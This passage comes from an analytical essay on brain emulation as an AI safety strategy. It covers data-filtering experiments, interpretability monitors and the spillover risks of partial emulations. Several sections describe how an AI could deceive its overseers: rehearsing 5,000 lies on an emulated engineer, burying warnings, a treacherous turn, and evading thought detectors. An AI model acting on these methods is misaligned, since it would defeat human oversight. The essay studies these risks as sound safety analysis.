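or 200 megabytes. That is about a ten-millionth of the connectome. The mutual information between the weights and the connectome can't exceed what the weights can hold, so the network cannot store the person. If the connectome filled ten million books, the network would have room for one.

Compression wouldn't make it realistic for the network to memorise a person's connectome. Human brains have a lot in common, so the information that distinguishes one person might take far fewer than 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits. But that figure would have to shrink ten-million-fold to fit in the network's weights, and the network would then have no room left for what it needs to do its job. This calculation assumes that the AI has only its weights to rely on. An AI with access to the project's storage could look up the connectome instead of memorising it.

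A more serious reply is that manipulating somebody doesn't require a copy of them, and may require only a small, general model of how people think. A psychology textbook of 500,000 words takes about 3 megabytes as plain text, or 2.4 × 10⁷ bits, which is 1.5% of this network's capacity. Knowledge of one particular overseer can take even less space. For example, recording which of an AI's 1,024 cover stories an engineer will believe takes ten bits.

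A reader of Bensinger's transcript, posting as annxhe, wondered whether an AI could be deliberately limited to, say, a five-year-old's understanding of people while its understanding of physics had no limit. Such an AI would certainly model people worse than today's language models do. But five-year-olds can already lie, and this AI would be brilliant at everything else.

A low bit count therefore rules out a hidden copy of the person, but it is only weak evidence against manipulation. For a segmentation network, the training is better reassurance, because it included no examples of human behaviour and did not reward learning it.

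### Rehearsing a lie on an emulation

One can argue that the whole project is human modelling because its purpose is to build a human model. A working emulation would be the most accurate one possible, better than any questionnaire or language model, because it would reproduce the process that generates the person's behaviour.

Kumar and Garrabrant don't discuss emulations, but their warning about manipulation applies more strongly here, because an AI that could question an emulation wouldn't need to understand human psychology. It could tell the emulated person a lie, look for signs of suspicion, restore the saved copy and try another lie. A frozen emulation would suit this well because it can't remember the failed attempts, and thirty seconds of accurate emulation may be long enough to see whether the person believes a lie.

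Suppose that one lie in a thousand would fool a particular engineer, and that the AI can't tell in advance which. If it picks one and tries it on the real engineer, it has a 0.1% chance of success. If it first tries 5,000 different lies on an accurate emulation of the engineer, the chance that at least one of them works is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

It then needs to tell the real engineer only that one.

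The plan is to emulate alignment researchers, who are the people most likely to be checking the AI, or at least to have trained with those who do. So even if the person scanned isn't the person checking the AI, a lie that fools one careful researcher may well fool the other, though it isn't certain to.

This danger depends on whether the AI can access the emulation. If the emulation runs on a computer the AI can't reach, the AI can't rehearse anything on it, however accurate it is. The argument therefore shows that the project creates a human model, but not that the AI contains or can use one. The danger is most worrying while the AI is still tuning the emulation, because tuning may require the same access as rehearsal.

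### The photocopier argument

Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that one can copy a brain without understanding it. If they are right, perhaps an AI could do so, much as a photocopier can reproduce a contract without understanding it.

They give an example of how a simulation could reproduce features of the brain that nobody has noticed. Some neuroscientists think that the brain binds features into a single concept through groups of neurons that oscillate in step. If they are right, and the oscillations arise from the properties of the neurons and their connections, then a correct simulation of those properties will produce the oscillations even if nobody adds them deliberately or knows they exist. The same could be true of a person's sense of humour or honesty.

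Sandberg and Bostrom also describe a trade-off that supports the copier argument. They list eleven levels at which a program could simulate a brain, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions. Simulating modules takes relatively little computing power, but the programmer has to know what each brain area computes. Simulating molecules takes enormous computing power, but it relies mostly on physics that scientists already understand. Developers who wanted to keep an AI ignorant of people could therefore use more computing power to run a more detailed simulation than they otherwise needed.

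But Sandberg and Bostrom concede that somebody will need some broader understanding of the brain, though they expect it to fall far short of explaining the mind. Emulation would still take more understanding than photocopying does, including at the testing stage, where the AI is most likely to learn about the person. People could do the testing instead, but the AI would then learn about people from their corrections.

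Unlike a photocopier, which cannot read, this AI would be an outstanding scientist whose job is to work out from data how neurons function. If it can discover the rule by which a synapse changes, it can probably discover what a circuit is for, if it has any reason to look. Garrabrant had a related worry that any system might need to think about agents to do anything very powerful, whatever its developers had asked it to work on.

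The copier argument shows that an AI can copy a brain without understanding people, which is enough to answer the charge that the plan is incoherent. But it doesn't show that a very capable AI working with large amounts of data about brains would remain ignorant of people, and the plan's safety depends on that ignorance.

### Copying a person without a scan

Some people have proposed making emulations without scanning a brain. *Digital Immortality* distinguishes direct uploading, which uses a brain scan, from indirect uploading, in which a future AI reconstructs somebody's personality from the traces they leave behind. It suggests a programme for leaving more traces, with days set aside for filming a commentary on your stream of consciousness, recording interviews with friends, and making art.

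Training an AI to predict a person from what they said and did avoids the microscopes, but it is much worse than scanning at keeping human models out of AI. Because the AI's task is to predict a person, it belongs at the top of Shah's scale from the start. It also meets Kumar and Garrabrant's definition, because it learns from the person's words and actions. Scanning has an early stage in which the AI handles raw images that it can't interpret, but this approach has no such stage. As the AI's predictions improve, it becomes a more complete model of a human, which is what Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to avoid.

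The result is also less certain to be the right person. In Bensinger's transcript, a participant called Gurkenglas says that a GPT model will imitate whatever kind of human the prompt describes, and that the hard part is making the imitation capable enough. Hobson wasn't sure you can choose the kind of human so easily. Like the language model trained on a diary, a system trained on somebody's behaviour has to fill in whatever the behaviour didn't reveal with invented details.

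*Scanless Whole Brain Emulation* proposes growing a simulated brain from the beginning of its development. Researchers would simulate chemistry to build models of proteins, then use those to model the structures inside cells, and then whole cells. At each level, they would fit a detailed simulation to measurements, then train a second model to match it using less compute. The last step is to simulate the development of the nervous system. The post argues that this may not be much harder than ordinary emulation, because a useful emulation has to learn, and so has to form and prune connections as an adult brain does. A comment below the post mentions a different idea, uploading a person by predicting their important decisions.

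An AI could work on this for a long time without dealing with human behaviour. Until the last step, it would work with molecules and cells, and the post recommends starting with roundworms. The starting information is also small, since the post puts a human cell's DNA at 750 megabytes (6 × 10⁹ bits), about one three-millionth the size of the connectome in the earlier example. The simulated brain would contain no living person's memories, so its mutual information with any particular person would be low.

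Once grown, though, the simulated brain would be a running human mind, and an AI could rehearse lies on it as well as on any other. The post describes the idea as very speculative and predicts that people would build superintelligence first unless they stopped trying for a long time. A brain grown from a simulated embryo would also be unsuited to alignment work, because it would start out knowing nothing. Somebody would have to raise the simulated child, who would learn about people from whoever did.

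## Can the AI do this work without learning about people?

A very capable AI would find it much harder to learn about people from an emulation project if it never handled a human brain. It could develop the tools beforehand on other tissue, and people could then use them without it. Neither Hubinger nor Garrabrant describes this arrangement, but it is the simplest way to get an AI's help without giving it a scan of a person. It works only if the project rarely has to return to the AI for help and the AI doesn't already know much about people.

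### A one-way pipeline

The AI would work on the brains of flies, fish and mice, and on tissue from other organs. It would design the chemistry, the microscopes, and the programs that trace neurons and fit models to recordings. People would test each tool on animal tissue that the AI had never seen, then lock the design so that no program changes after it leaves the AI. They would take the tools to a second site, scan the human brain there, and process the scan on computers that the AI can't reach. If nothing ever came back from that site, even a very capable AI couldn't learn anything from the scan.

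A commenter on an AI safety forum suggested a similar sequence, in which a limited AGI would build a nanotechnology system that copies living tissue into a computer, starting with organs other than the brain, or perhaps with very small brains. Once the system had learned to copy tissue in general, people would try it on increasingly complex animals and finally on humans, without involving the AGI. The commenter expected the emulation to be inefficient and thought it would probably be too late by the time computers could run it. Another participant thought any AI able to do the neuroscience would have to be fairly general.

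A liver stores no memories, so practising on one would teach the AI about imaging and chemistry but not about how synapses hold what a brain has learnt. Small animal brains would be better practice. In the commenter's version, the copying system is still learning when it reaches humans, which makes it a second AI, and people would need the same assurances about it as about the first. A tool that stops learning before it reaches humans avoids this problem, but it can't adapt if human tissue turns out to be different.

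### Where human information gets back in

Human neurons are much larger than a mouse's, and a program trained to trace mouse neurons would probably make more mistakes on them. To correct for this, people could outline some human neurons by hand and retrain the program on the isolated computers. Early tracing networks learnt from a few dozen tiny blocks of tissue, so the outlining would be a small job compared with proofreading.

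Adapting the functional model would take more work. Researchers would have to record human neurons and fit the model again, and if the rules learnt from mice were wrong for humans, they would have to find the right rules without the AI. The project could instead give the AI recordings from human brain organoids. This would break a strict rule against human data, but it seems worthwhile because a clump of cells that was never part of anyone's brain reveals almost nothing about what people think or approve of.

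Repairs are harder to do without giving the AI human data, because nobody can plan them. Suppose a stain stops working halfway through the human brain. The engineers could try to fix it themselves, which might be slow. They could also reproduce the fault in a pig's brain and send the AI the pig data. But if the fault occurs only in human tissue, somebody has to describe it to the AI.

Such descriptions add up. Ten thousand fault reports of 500 words each come to five million words, ten times the length of the psychology textbook in the earlier example. Most of it would be about microscopes, but it would also show what the engineers notice and what they let pass. Suppose they filled in a form instead, with 20 questions and 16 possible answers to each. A report would then carry at most

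20 × log₂16 = 80 bits,

and all ten thousand would take up 100 kilobytes, about a three-hundredth as much as the written reports. The drawback is that a form can't describe a fault that nobody foresaw when writing it.

Somebody also has to judge whether the emulation behaves like the person whose brain was emulated. People who knew that person could do this by talking to it, but they are slow. If testing one setting took 20 conversations of ten minutes, a thousand settings would take about 3,300 hours, less than two years' work for one person. A million settings would take nearly 1,700 person-years. A simple search program could choose which settings to try next using only the testers' scores, and it would learn little except which settings score well. The project would have to rely on recordings of electrical activity for the very large number of settings inside individual neurons. Losing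 the testers' judgment there may not matter much, since tuning an emulation until it seems right is weak evidence that it works as the person does.

The task description gives the AI information about people from the start. A request for a microscope with eyepieces 65 millimetres apart and controls at desk height reveals something about the body of whoever will use it. *Thoughts on Human Models* mentions research by Shah and others on inferring people's preferences from the state they have left the world in, so a clever AI can learn more from such details than the writer intended. People could leave these details out by asking only for the optics and designing the rest themselves.

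A program could also score the AI's work. For example, the AI could propose a faster way to map a block of mouse brain, and a program could compare the result with a slower, more accurate map of the same block. In Bensinger's transcript, Garrabrant imagines posing engineering problems inside a physics simulation, where a computer could check the answer as it does in Go, though he calls this "super hard". Shah points out that an automated score can replace human judges if it depends only on the results. The AI would then get no human feedback on its reasoning, which is the kind of feedback that reveals most about the people giving it, but nobody would correct its reasoning.

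### Keeping a subject out of a model

The pipeline does little good if the AI already knows a lot about people when it starts. The best evidence on whether developers can keep a subject out of a model comes from experiments that tried to exclude medicine or dangerous biology.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They drew up a list of terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats, and their strictest filter removed every training document that contained at least two of those terms. This cut 8.42% of the documents from the main phase of training and 9.36% from the final phase. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge. On questions about the removed subject, they scored no better than chance when they had to rate each possible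 answer without seeing the others.

The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on chosen texts. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject. That is more than ten times what models withstood when developers added safeguards only after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated articles didn't restore the knowledge at all.

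O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models still answered well when they could read the abstract. A second safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, made their answers worse. But every combination of safeguards failed when the team both fine-tuned a model and gave it the documents. An AI that had never learnt any psychology might likewise be able to use a psychology paper left in its files.

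Developers can also filter out parts of documents instead of whole ones. GPT-2 was trained on English pages, but it picked up basic French from the few words of French that some of them contained. Scientific papers similarly contain stray information about people, in their acknowledgements and in remarks about what reviewers wanted. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters while trying to keep the rest of biology. When they removed individual medical tokens from the training data, the largest model was as bad at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting the computing power only about thirtyfold.

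A less encouraging finding is how easily the knowledge returns. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured how much medical text a filtered model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. They also tested active suppression, in which they followed every 50 ordinary training steps with one that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. The table gives their results for models with about a billion parameters. The conversion to words assumes three-quarters of a word per token.

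| How developers removed medicine | Medical tokens needed to recover | Roughly, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 0.10 million | 75,000 |
| Removing documents, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million | 110,000 |
| Removing individual tokens | 0.23 million | 170,000 |
| Removing documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 1.6 million |

These models had trained on about 20 billion tokens. Training them further on a single short book, one part in 200,000 of that amount, was enough to undo the document filter. Even with suppression, undoing the filtering took only about one part in 10,000.

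The results of O'Brien and colleagues look far better, but the two experiments measured different things. Predicting medical text depends partly on knowing its vocabulary and style, which a model can probably pick up quickly, while answering questions about biological threats requires specific facts. The unfiltered model in Glarou and Jaggi's test was also small, so it was easier to catch up with. A filtered AI would probably learn to follow talk about people quickly but take longer to learn detailed facts about them.

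Knowledge about people is difficult to filter out. Medicine and dangerous biology make up a modest share of the training text, but people wrote nearly all of it and much of it is about them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to go along with a harmful request. A filter could probably keep out the names and working habits of the engineers who check the AI, since few documents contain them, but a general sense of what persuades people is spread through almost everything anyone writes. To keep that out, developers would probably have to give up ordinary text and train on measurements, simulations and formal mathematics.

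Suppression is also an odd fit for this purpose. It works by repeatedly exposing the model to the unwanted subject during training, so developers would have to show writing about people to an AI they wanted to keep ignorant of people.

### Policing thoughts about people

Developers would want to check that the exclusion had worked. Garrabrant favours AI without human models mainly because this check should be easier than the alternative. In Bensinger's transcript, he says that the 2019 essay left out this point and that it has since become central to his thinking.

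Suppose that inspectors can partly read an AI's thoughts and find one that amounts to "the engineer reads the summary first". A helpful AI might think this so that it can put an important warning in the summary, while a deceptive one might think it so that it can bury the warning on page 40. If the AI is allowed to think about people, the inspectors have to work out which it is doing. A ban on thinking about people is easier to check, because the thought itself is a violation whatever its purpose.

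When Garrabrant calls modelling people "close" to manipulating them, he mostly means that the two look alike from the outside, though he also thinks a system might slip from one into the other.

A ban requires inspectors to show that an AI never thinks about people. Reading some of its thoughts can show that it does, but to rule this out, inspectors would need something close to a complete account of what goes on inside it. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years working towards such an account by breaking neural networks into understandable parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team has largely turned to work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A full account may still be possible, but two of the groups best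 placed to produce one no longer make it their main aim.

Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable way to monitor it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words are more promising. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one made from two copies of the model under inspection. One copy turns a piece of internal activity into a text description, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. The team trains the two copies together to make the rebuilt activity match the original, which rewards informative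 descriptions.

The descriptions have included users' gender and occupation, where the model could infer these from context. They have also shown that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being tested. An inspector enforcing Garrabrant's ban would look for thoughts like these. But the method starts with a model that already knows a human language, so an AI trained only on measurements and mathematics couldn't describe its thoughts in English. Developers could perhaps teach English to a copy and keep the copy away from the original, but nobody knows whether the translations would be accurate. Even for ordinary language models, Lindsey says it is increasingly urgent to improve and evaluate methods that inspect internal activity.

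Some invented numbers show where a ban helps and where it doesn't. Suppose that a detector misses half of all thoughts about people, and that its misses are independent. An AI that had 20 such thoughts would escape notice only

0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.0001%

of the time. Under a ban, one confirmed detection is enough to stop the project, so even a mediocre detector would do. False alarms would be a nuisance, since a rate of one in a million would still produce 10,000 alarms from ten billion internal states, but other software could sort through most of them.

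The weak point is the assumption that misses are independent. An AI that has never encountered the idea of a person might represent its overseers as something else, such as a process that returns fault reports and sometimes shuts things down. A detector that looks for familiar human concepts could miss this representation every time, and the AI could still learn to exploit the process.

Developers could also test whether the AI is ignorant about people by training a copy of it on facts about them, measuring how fast it learns, and then deleting the copy. If the copy learns as slowly as a system known to have had no training on the subject, the AI probably has no hidden knowledge of it. O'Brien and colleagues cite a similar argument, that resistance to many kinds of tampering is strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They also warn that a better attack might always reveal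 more. The retraining test doesn't require anyone to understand the AI's thoughts, so it looks more practical today than a complete inspection.

### An AI capable enough to find out

All these measures limit the information the AI receives, but a more capable AI can do more with less information. Shah raises this worry in Bensinger's transcript. He mostly accepts that a STEM AI slightly smarter than people would be safe, because it would need to understand people to carry out a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to act against its developers. He is much less sure about an AI much smarter than that. If it had goals, it would probably want more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the outside world, including people, and it might learn about them very quickly.

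The filtering experiments give this some support. O'Brien's filtered models could already use knowledge they first encountered in a document. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need less fine-tuning, as a share of their original training, to recover what the filter removed. They also found that filtered models keep enough information to tell medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model can, though they are poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A capable AI might similarly detect that its developers had left something out and roughly identify the subject. But none of these models searched for the missing subject, so the experiments don't show that an AI would try to learn it.

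Garrabrant wasn't sure how capable the AI would have to be, and thought his own example, with Jupiter as a computer, might need an AI far above human level. The plan therefore depends on the engineering taking less ability than working out what people are like from scraps of information. That is plainly true of tracing neurons, but nobody knows whether it is true of inventing a new kind of scanner or running the factories.

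Hubinger warned that a STEM AI might also build other models that do think about people. He notes that any system that produces other systems has trouble passing its safety guarantees on to them, and he considers this especially bad for STEM AI. The problem is worse still in an emulation project, because the work includes building other models. A program for tracing neurons or fitting the functional model may itself be a trained network, and it would go straight to the computers that hold the human brain.

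People could reduce this risk by accepting only a short description of a network and how to train it, then training it themselves on data they had chosen. A 20-kilobyte description has far less room to hide anything than a 200-megabyte network, and engineers can read all of it. The drawbacks are that people would lose whatever the AI's own trained version did better and would have to pay for the training again. The isolated computers provide a second protection, because a tool that did learn something about the person could not send it to the AI.

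### The nearest systems today

The leading general models of 2026 all learn from human text, so none of them could fill the AI's role in this plan. The closest thing to an AI with no model of humans is a specialised scientific system, such as a network that traces neurons or predicts protein shapes.

Evo 2, a model that analyses and generates DNA, comes close to having learnt nothing about people, because it was trained on genomes instead of text. *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025) describes its training data as covering all domains of life, and treats human DNA as part of what the model has already learnt. So even this model was trained on human data, although a genome is very little help in predicting how anyone will answer a question.

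Evo 2's developers also deliberately excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tests whether fine-tuning the model on such viruses restores the missing ability. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) runs similar tests on protein models, comparing how filtered and unfiltered models of the same size learn from viral sequences. Researchers are therefore already studying deliberate data exclusion in specialised science models, though its purpose there is to prevent misuse.

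These systems lack generality. In Bensinger's transcript, Shah cited AlphaFold as proof that an AI can do some superhuman science without learning from people. But he would bet against this approach producing an AI that reasons well about science in general, because learning how to reason from humans is much easier than rediscovering how to do it. Garrabrant thought that developers could build some general principles of good decision-making into an AI without having it imitate anybody, but he hadn't worked out a method.

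Companies have little commercial reason to find a way for AI to do this work without learning about people. A commenter, PoignardAzur, asked below the transcript why companies would choose these methods over whatever gives the best results soonest and most cheaply. Shah replied that he and Garrabrant both knew about the problem, and guessed Garrabrant would say that any plan has to include some hard step. For now, an emulation project could use systems that know almost nothing about people to trace neurons and predict protein shapes, but it would have to leave inventing new scanners to human engineers or to models trained on human text.

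## What risks arise before a complete emulation exists?

Keeping human data away from an AI prevents it from learning about people through an emulation project, but other AI developers could still use the project's findings about brains. Long before anyone could run a complete emulation, researchers would know how parts of the brain work, and companies could use that knowledge to build more capable AI. The researchers would also have to run faulty emulations of animals and people, some of which might suffer.

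### How half an emulation could do harm

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom warned that research aimed at emulation could instead produce neuromorphic AI, which uses some of the brain's methods without copying any person. He thought it might be less safe than either an emulation or an AI designed from scratch. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen went further in 2026 and argued that emulation research is harmful by default.

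Benson-Tilsen objects to partial brain emulations, which researchers would have to create before a true emulation. A partial brain emulation is software that reproduces some useful part of how a brain works without reproducing a whole person, or the knowledge needed to write such software. It needn't talk or think, and an accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron could count. Benson-Tilsen would welcome a true emulation, one that kept behaving as a human would over long periods, because the emulated person could raise their own intelligence and perhaps find a way to stop AGI from killing everyone.

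The argument is that researchers will solve parts of the problem long before the rest, as usually happens in science, because some brains are smaller than others, some regions are easier to reach, and some processes take milliseconds while others take weeks. Benson-Tilsen thinks it very unlikely that a project would collect no data for the first 95% of its life and then collect everything at once.

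An emulation can rescue people only if it is a powerful mind, so its builders must learn how to give a computer powerful abilities some time before they finish. Making a capable copy is also easier than making a fully human one, because a copy whose social emotions were slightly wrong might still be an excellent engineer. A project that stalls is therefore likely to have reproduced some of the brain's abilities without the traits that would make a copy safe.

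AI companies are best placed to use the partial results of a brain emulation project. They employ many researchers to turn ideas about intelligence into products, and they have the computers to test those ideas. They could enlarge a partial emulation and train it on profitable tasks, which would make it more capable and less human.

Benson-Tilsen concludes that solving almost everything about emulation would be great, but that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of it would be quite bad. A project that makes real progress will most likely end up in that range. Whether the research is a bad bet then depends on how much good full success would do compared with the harm from partial success. If the good were ten times the harm, a project that was making progress would need better than a one in eleven chance of finishing to be a good bet.

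Benson-Tilsen sees a precedent in alignment research. Some of it engaged publicly with the ideas behind advanced AI, and in Benson-Tilsen's view it sped AI up without finding out how to align it. Neuroscience has given AI developers much less so far, which Benson-Tilsen puts down to how little neuroscientists yet understand. That would change as a project got close to a working emulation. (Benson-Tilsen is not a neuroscientist, and describes these opinions as mostly recent.)

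### Secrecy, blind copying and leaving out learning

One possible answer is to do all the work inside a single well-funded project that publishes nothing until it has a complete emulation. Benson-Tilsen doubts that so large a project could keep its secrets for the many years it would need. In an invented example, 100 people understand the important results, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of leaking them or taking them to an AI company. The chance of ten years without a leak is

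0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%.

A smaller team would leak less, but it would also have fewer people to solve a very hard problem.

A project could also try to copy the brain without understanding it. With a scanner that recorded every atom, it could simulate the atoms without learning anything general about intelligence. Benson-Tilsen accepts that this is coherent but thinks no real project could work this way, because it would have to simplify the simulation to run it. Steven Byrnes agrees, and compares it to simulating a computer chip one transistor at a time. He says even the fastest modern computer couldn't run the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time that way.

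Even a project that succeeds in copying a whole human brain would create a risk, because anyone who can do that can also copy a small piece of cortex, which others can then train to do something else. Staff take methods with them when they change jobs, and knowing that something is possible helps competitors repeat it.

The last way to avoid the risk is to leave learning out of the emulation. The dangerous knowledge may lie in the slow molecular changes behind learning, in which case building an emulation that can't learn would reveal nothing important. Benson-Tilsen replies that such an emulation wouldn't be worth much either, because a human who lasts one minute would be about as useful as the language models developers already have.

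This reply is less secure than the other two because it depends on what people can do with many short-lived copies. One reader on LessWrong, a forum where Benson-Tilsen posted the argument, suggested using the copies to approximate HCH, the tree of people who consult copies of themselves. Benson-Tilsen asked whether anyone would give a substantial chance that copies that each last 30 seconds, arranged in this way, could save the world within five years. A positive answer might change Benson-Tilsen's mind about connectome-based emulation projects.

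### What other readers objected

Another reader thought that a sensible project would start with flies and mice, and that an emulated mouse would never become a runaway superintelligence however long it ran. Benson-Tilsen agreed that the mouse wasn't the danger, but said that while the project worked its way up to humans, somebody else could take the emulated mouse cortex, make it many times larger and train it. If that failed, they could try a monkey or a chimpanzee.

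The same reader doubted that a scan would reveal how intelligence works, since developers can already inspect every number inside a language model and this has not given them a theory of intelligence. The comparison is good, but it only partly answers the argument, because companies can enlarge and retrain a network without understanding it, as they routinely do with language models.

The reader also argued that leaks hardly matter, because AI companies are progressing rapidly without help from brains and will build superintelligence anyway unless governments ban AI research. If governments do ban it, the reader said, emulation is the safest thing left to fund. Benson-Tilsen answered that the case for emulation assumes an emulated person could do something important that AI cannot, such as quickly increase their own intelligence. If so, the project would be the first to put that ability into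 a computer. During a ban, it would amount to AGI research and make the ban harder to maintain.

That reply is hard to answer for anyone who expects emulations to outthink the best AI. It is weaker if emulated researchers are valuable mainly because people can trust them, and if AI already matches or exceeds their abilities. AI companies would then learn little from a partial emulation.

### Byrnes's case for mapping the wiring

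Byrnes agrees that a project aimed at a true human emulation would create dangerous capabilities before it finished. But he has argued since 2023 that connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, is good for AI safety.

In his theory, the cortex, the cerebellum and some other regions run large learning algorithms, and anyone who understood those algorithms could soon build superhuman AGI. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain the innate drives that make pain bad and food good, along with the social instincts from which, he thinks, friendship and morality develop. He wants researchers to understand these drives long before they understand the learning algorithms, so that whoever builds a brain-like AI will know how to give it something like compassion.

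A connectome should help more with the drives. A map of the cortex mostly records what one brain has already learnt, much as the finished weights of a neural network do, and reveals only indirectly how the brain learnt it. Neuroscientists have also studied the cortex so heavily that Byrnes expects a bigger map to add little. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, each with its own function. He estimates that researchers carefully characterise about ten groups a year, so 3,000 would take 300 years. A complete map could save a great deal of time by showing which groups deserve attention.

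Byrnes also thought in 2023 that, with enough effort and luck, much better connectomics could bring emulation a year or two before other forms of AGI. If complete human connectomes were already on a hard drive when scientists worked out how the brain learns, an emulation project could start from them at once. With good secrecy, emulations might then exist for a few years before any other AGI.

Byrnes himself has serious doubts about this. A connectome leaves out glia, gene activity and many chemical signals, and nobody can simulate all of these in full. To decide what to leave out, researchers need to know what a part of the brain does and how it could do it, which is also what an AI developer needs to know. So by the time anyone can emulate a brain, somebody can probably build a brain-like AI, and Byrnes expects that to happen first.

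Emulation could also fall years behind AI, because an emulation project has to reproduce poorly understood parts of the brain correctly, whereas an AI developer can replace them with invented ones. The project may also have to translate a person's memories into a form that suits computer chips, perhaps with losses. If researchers understood the cortex but not the innate drives, their emulations might be as clever as the original people but lack whatever had made those people safe.

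Benson-Tilsen is only slightly persuaded by the case for connectomics. Many researchers have promised large gains in safety for a small acceleration of AI development, and neither they nor their funders could tell beforehand which promises were sound. Byrnes thinks this history is a reason to be suspicious, but not to refuse to examine each case. Benson-Tilsen also thinks treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay AGI significantly, while Byrnes considers that extremely unlikely and wants to prepare for AGI instead. Byrnes's own project is slow, since he has in mind a basic human connectome around 2040 or 2050.

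Byrnes has good reason not to treat all brain research alike, because mapping the brain's wiring carries different risks from discovering how synapses learn. But an emulation that can learn needs both, so his case for connectomics covers only part of an emulation project. The circuits he most wants to understand, and considers safest to study, produce human social instincts. An AI that worked out how they operate would be learning what people care about, so an AI that is meant not to model people should stay away from them.

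### Flourish and the size of the effect

At least one company is already looking for ideas in the brain. Flourish, founded in 2025 by the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon and the former Amazon executive Rob Williams, wants to build AI that uses far less power than today's language models. Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported in April that the company was in talks with investors. *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (Deutscher, 2026), which relies partly on a report in *Wired*, says that by June Flourish had raised $500 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, with about a fifth of the money coming from Bezos.

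In its pitch, the company says that a server graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as the brain to process information, and that it hopes to cut AI's power use by more than a factor of ten. Deutscher reports that the company plans to have its own neuroscience laboratory, with electron microscopes, to study cortical columns, small groups of neurons that may be the cortex's repeating unit. The company reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. Benson-Tilsen quotes one of its neuroscientists as wanting data "to support the discovery of the core algorithm" of the brain.

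The company Flourish shows that there is demand for partial brain emulations. Benson-Tilsen fears that an emulation project would produce a cheap, accurate model of a cortical column, and Flourish would want such a model. The company's existence doesn't yet show that the model would speed up AI. It could even weaken the case against emulation research, as Benson-Tilsen acknowledges. If Flourish or another group discovers the brain's algorithms first, an emulation project will have fewer dangerous findings left to reveal.

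A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, puts a number on the spillover. Let *F* be the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, *I* the money invested in emulation, *S* the yearly spending on neuroscience relevant to computation, and *T* the number of years until AGI. Neuroscience then accounts for *F × T* years of progress, and the investment makes up *I / (S × T)* of the spending. Multiplying the two gives the time by which the investment brings AGI forward:

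*F × T × I / (S × T) = F × I / S* years.

*T* cancels, so the answer is the same whether AGI is five or twenty years away. The memo's central guess for *F* is 3%. It estimates relevant spending at $1–2 billion a year, so an investment of $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending. The result is 0.0021 years, or about 0.8 days, with a range from 0.2 to 4 days.

The 3% is an average over very different possibilities, and the most likely value in the memo is zero. Neuroscience might deserve 20% of the credit for the major inventions in deep learning over the field's whole history, 5% over the past 15 years and almost none over the past five. The memo also allows for a sudden breakthrough. If neuroscience had a 20% chance per decade of supplying a missing idea worth five years of progress, *F* would be 10%. The estimate is rough. Anthropic's language model, Claude, wrote most of the appendices,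 including the one with this calculation, according to a note on the memo.

The memo's one-day estimate and Benson-Tilsen's fear concern different situations, so they don't necessarily conflict. The memo assumes that $100 million of emulation research will influence AI about as much per dollar as neuroscience generally does. Benson-Tilsen considers what happens if a project gets close to a working human emulation, and expects the past to be a poor guide because no project has ever got close.

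Suppose that such a near-success would bring AGI forward by two years. An expected loss of 0.8 days then implies about a one in a thousand chance that the $100 million leads to a near-success, which seems reasonable for a sum so far below the cost of a human emulation. A project with a serious chance of success would be much larger. If the expected loss grew in proportion to spending, it would be about 80 days for $10 billion, although this probably overstates the harm from buying microscopes and understates the harm from discovering how synapses learn.

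So the spillover is a weak reason to oppose today's small emulation projects. It is a much better reason to worry about having a powerful AI do the research, because that AI's job would include finding rules that other developers could use. Hubinger proposed emulation because he feared that a STEM AI's inventions might make advanced AI easier to build without making it easier to align. If Benson-Tilsen is right, emulation research could have the same effect. Developers could publish the scanning methods and limit the damage by keeping the functional model secret, but they would have to keep it secret until the emulation worked.

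### Faulty copies that might suffer

The first attempt at a human emulation would contain mistakes. Mistakes in the learning rules might change the person's moods, memory and personality, as long-term drug use can, while leaving them recognisable. They could also put the emulation into states that no living brain can enter. According to the memo, uploading a person may produce someone "effectively drunk or insane".

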